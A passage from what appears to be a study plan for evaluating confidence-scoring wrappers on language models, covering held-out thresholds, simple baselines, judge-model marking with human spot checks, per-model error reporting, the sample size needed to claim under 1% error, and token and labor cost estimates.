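2. Set aside 500 questions for choosing scores and thresholds and 1,000 for testing. Make the test questions hard enough that the commercial model gets at least 60 wrong, so that the test can reveal a score that has stopped working.
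3. Let each model answer as it would for a customer, with its usual reasoning and answer length. Save every reply and setting, so that other groups can test new text-based wrappers after the commercial model has been retired.
4. Compare the new wrapper with stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and the length of the answer. A complicated method that can't beat these on the commercial model isn't worth maintaining.
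5. Fix the score and threshold before looking at the test questions, as Chatrath and colleagues do with their oversight policies. Then move the wrapper from an open model to the commercial one and measure it with the old threshold and with a refitted one.
6. Mark the answers against references, using a judge from a different model family where wording varies. Have a person check 100 marks per model, half of them "wrong", and report how often the judge was mistaken.
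7. Report the base error, answer rate and selective risk for every model separately, along with the order of the methods. An average over five models would hide a reversal like BSDetector's.

To also claim an error rate below 1%, the group needs at least 299 accepted answers to ordinary questions from the intended service, all of them correct.

Ten samples of 1,000 tokens for each of 1,500 questions come to 15 million tokens, which would cost $225 for the commercial model at $15 per million. Mouzouni's rule, which stops sampling once the leading answers are clear, cut API costs by about half. Testing the open models takes about a fifth as many combinations of model and question as McCabe and Huang's experiments, though longer answers will use more computing for each. Checking 100 marks for each of the five models takes about 25 hours, so labor is likely to cost more than computing.
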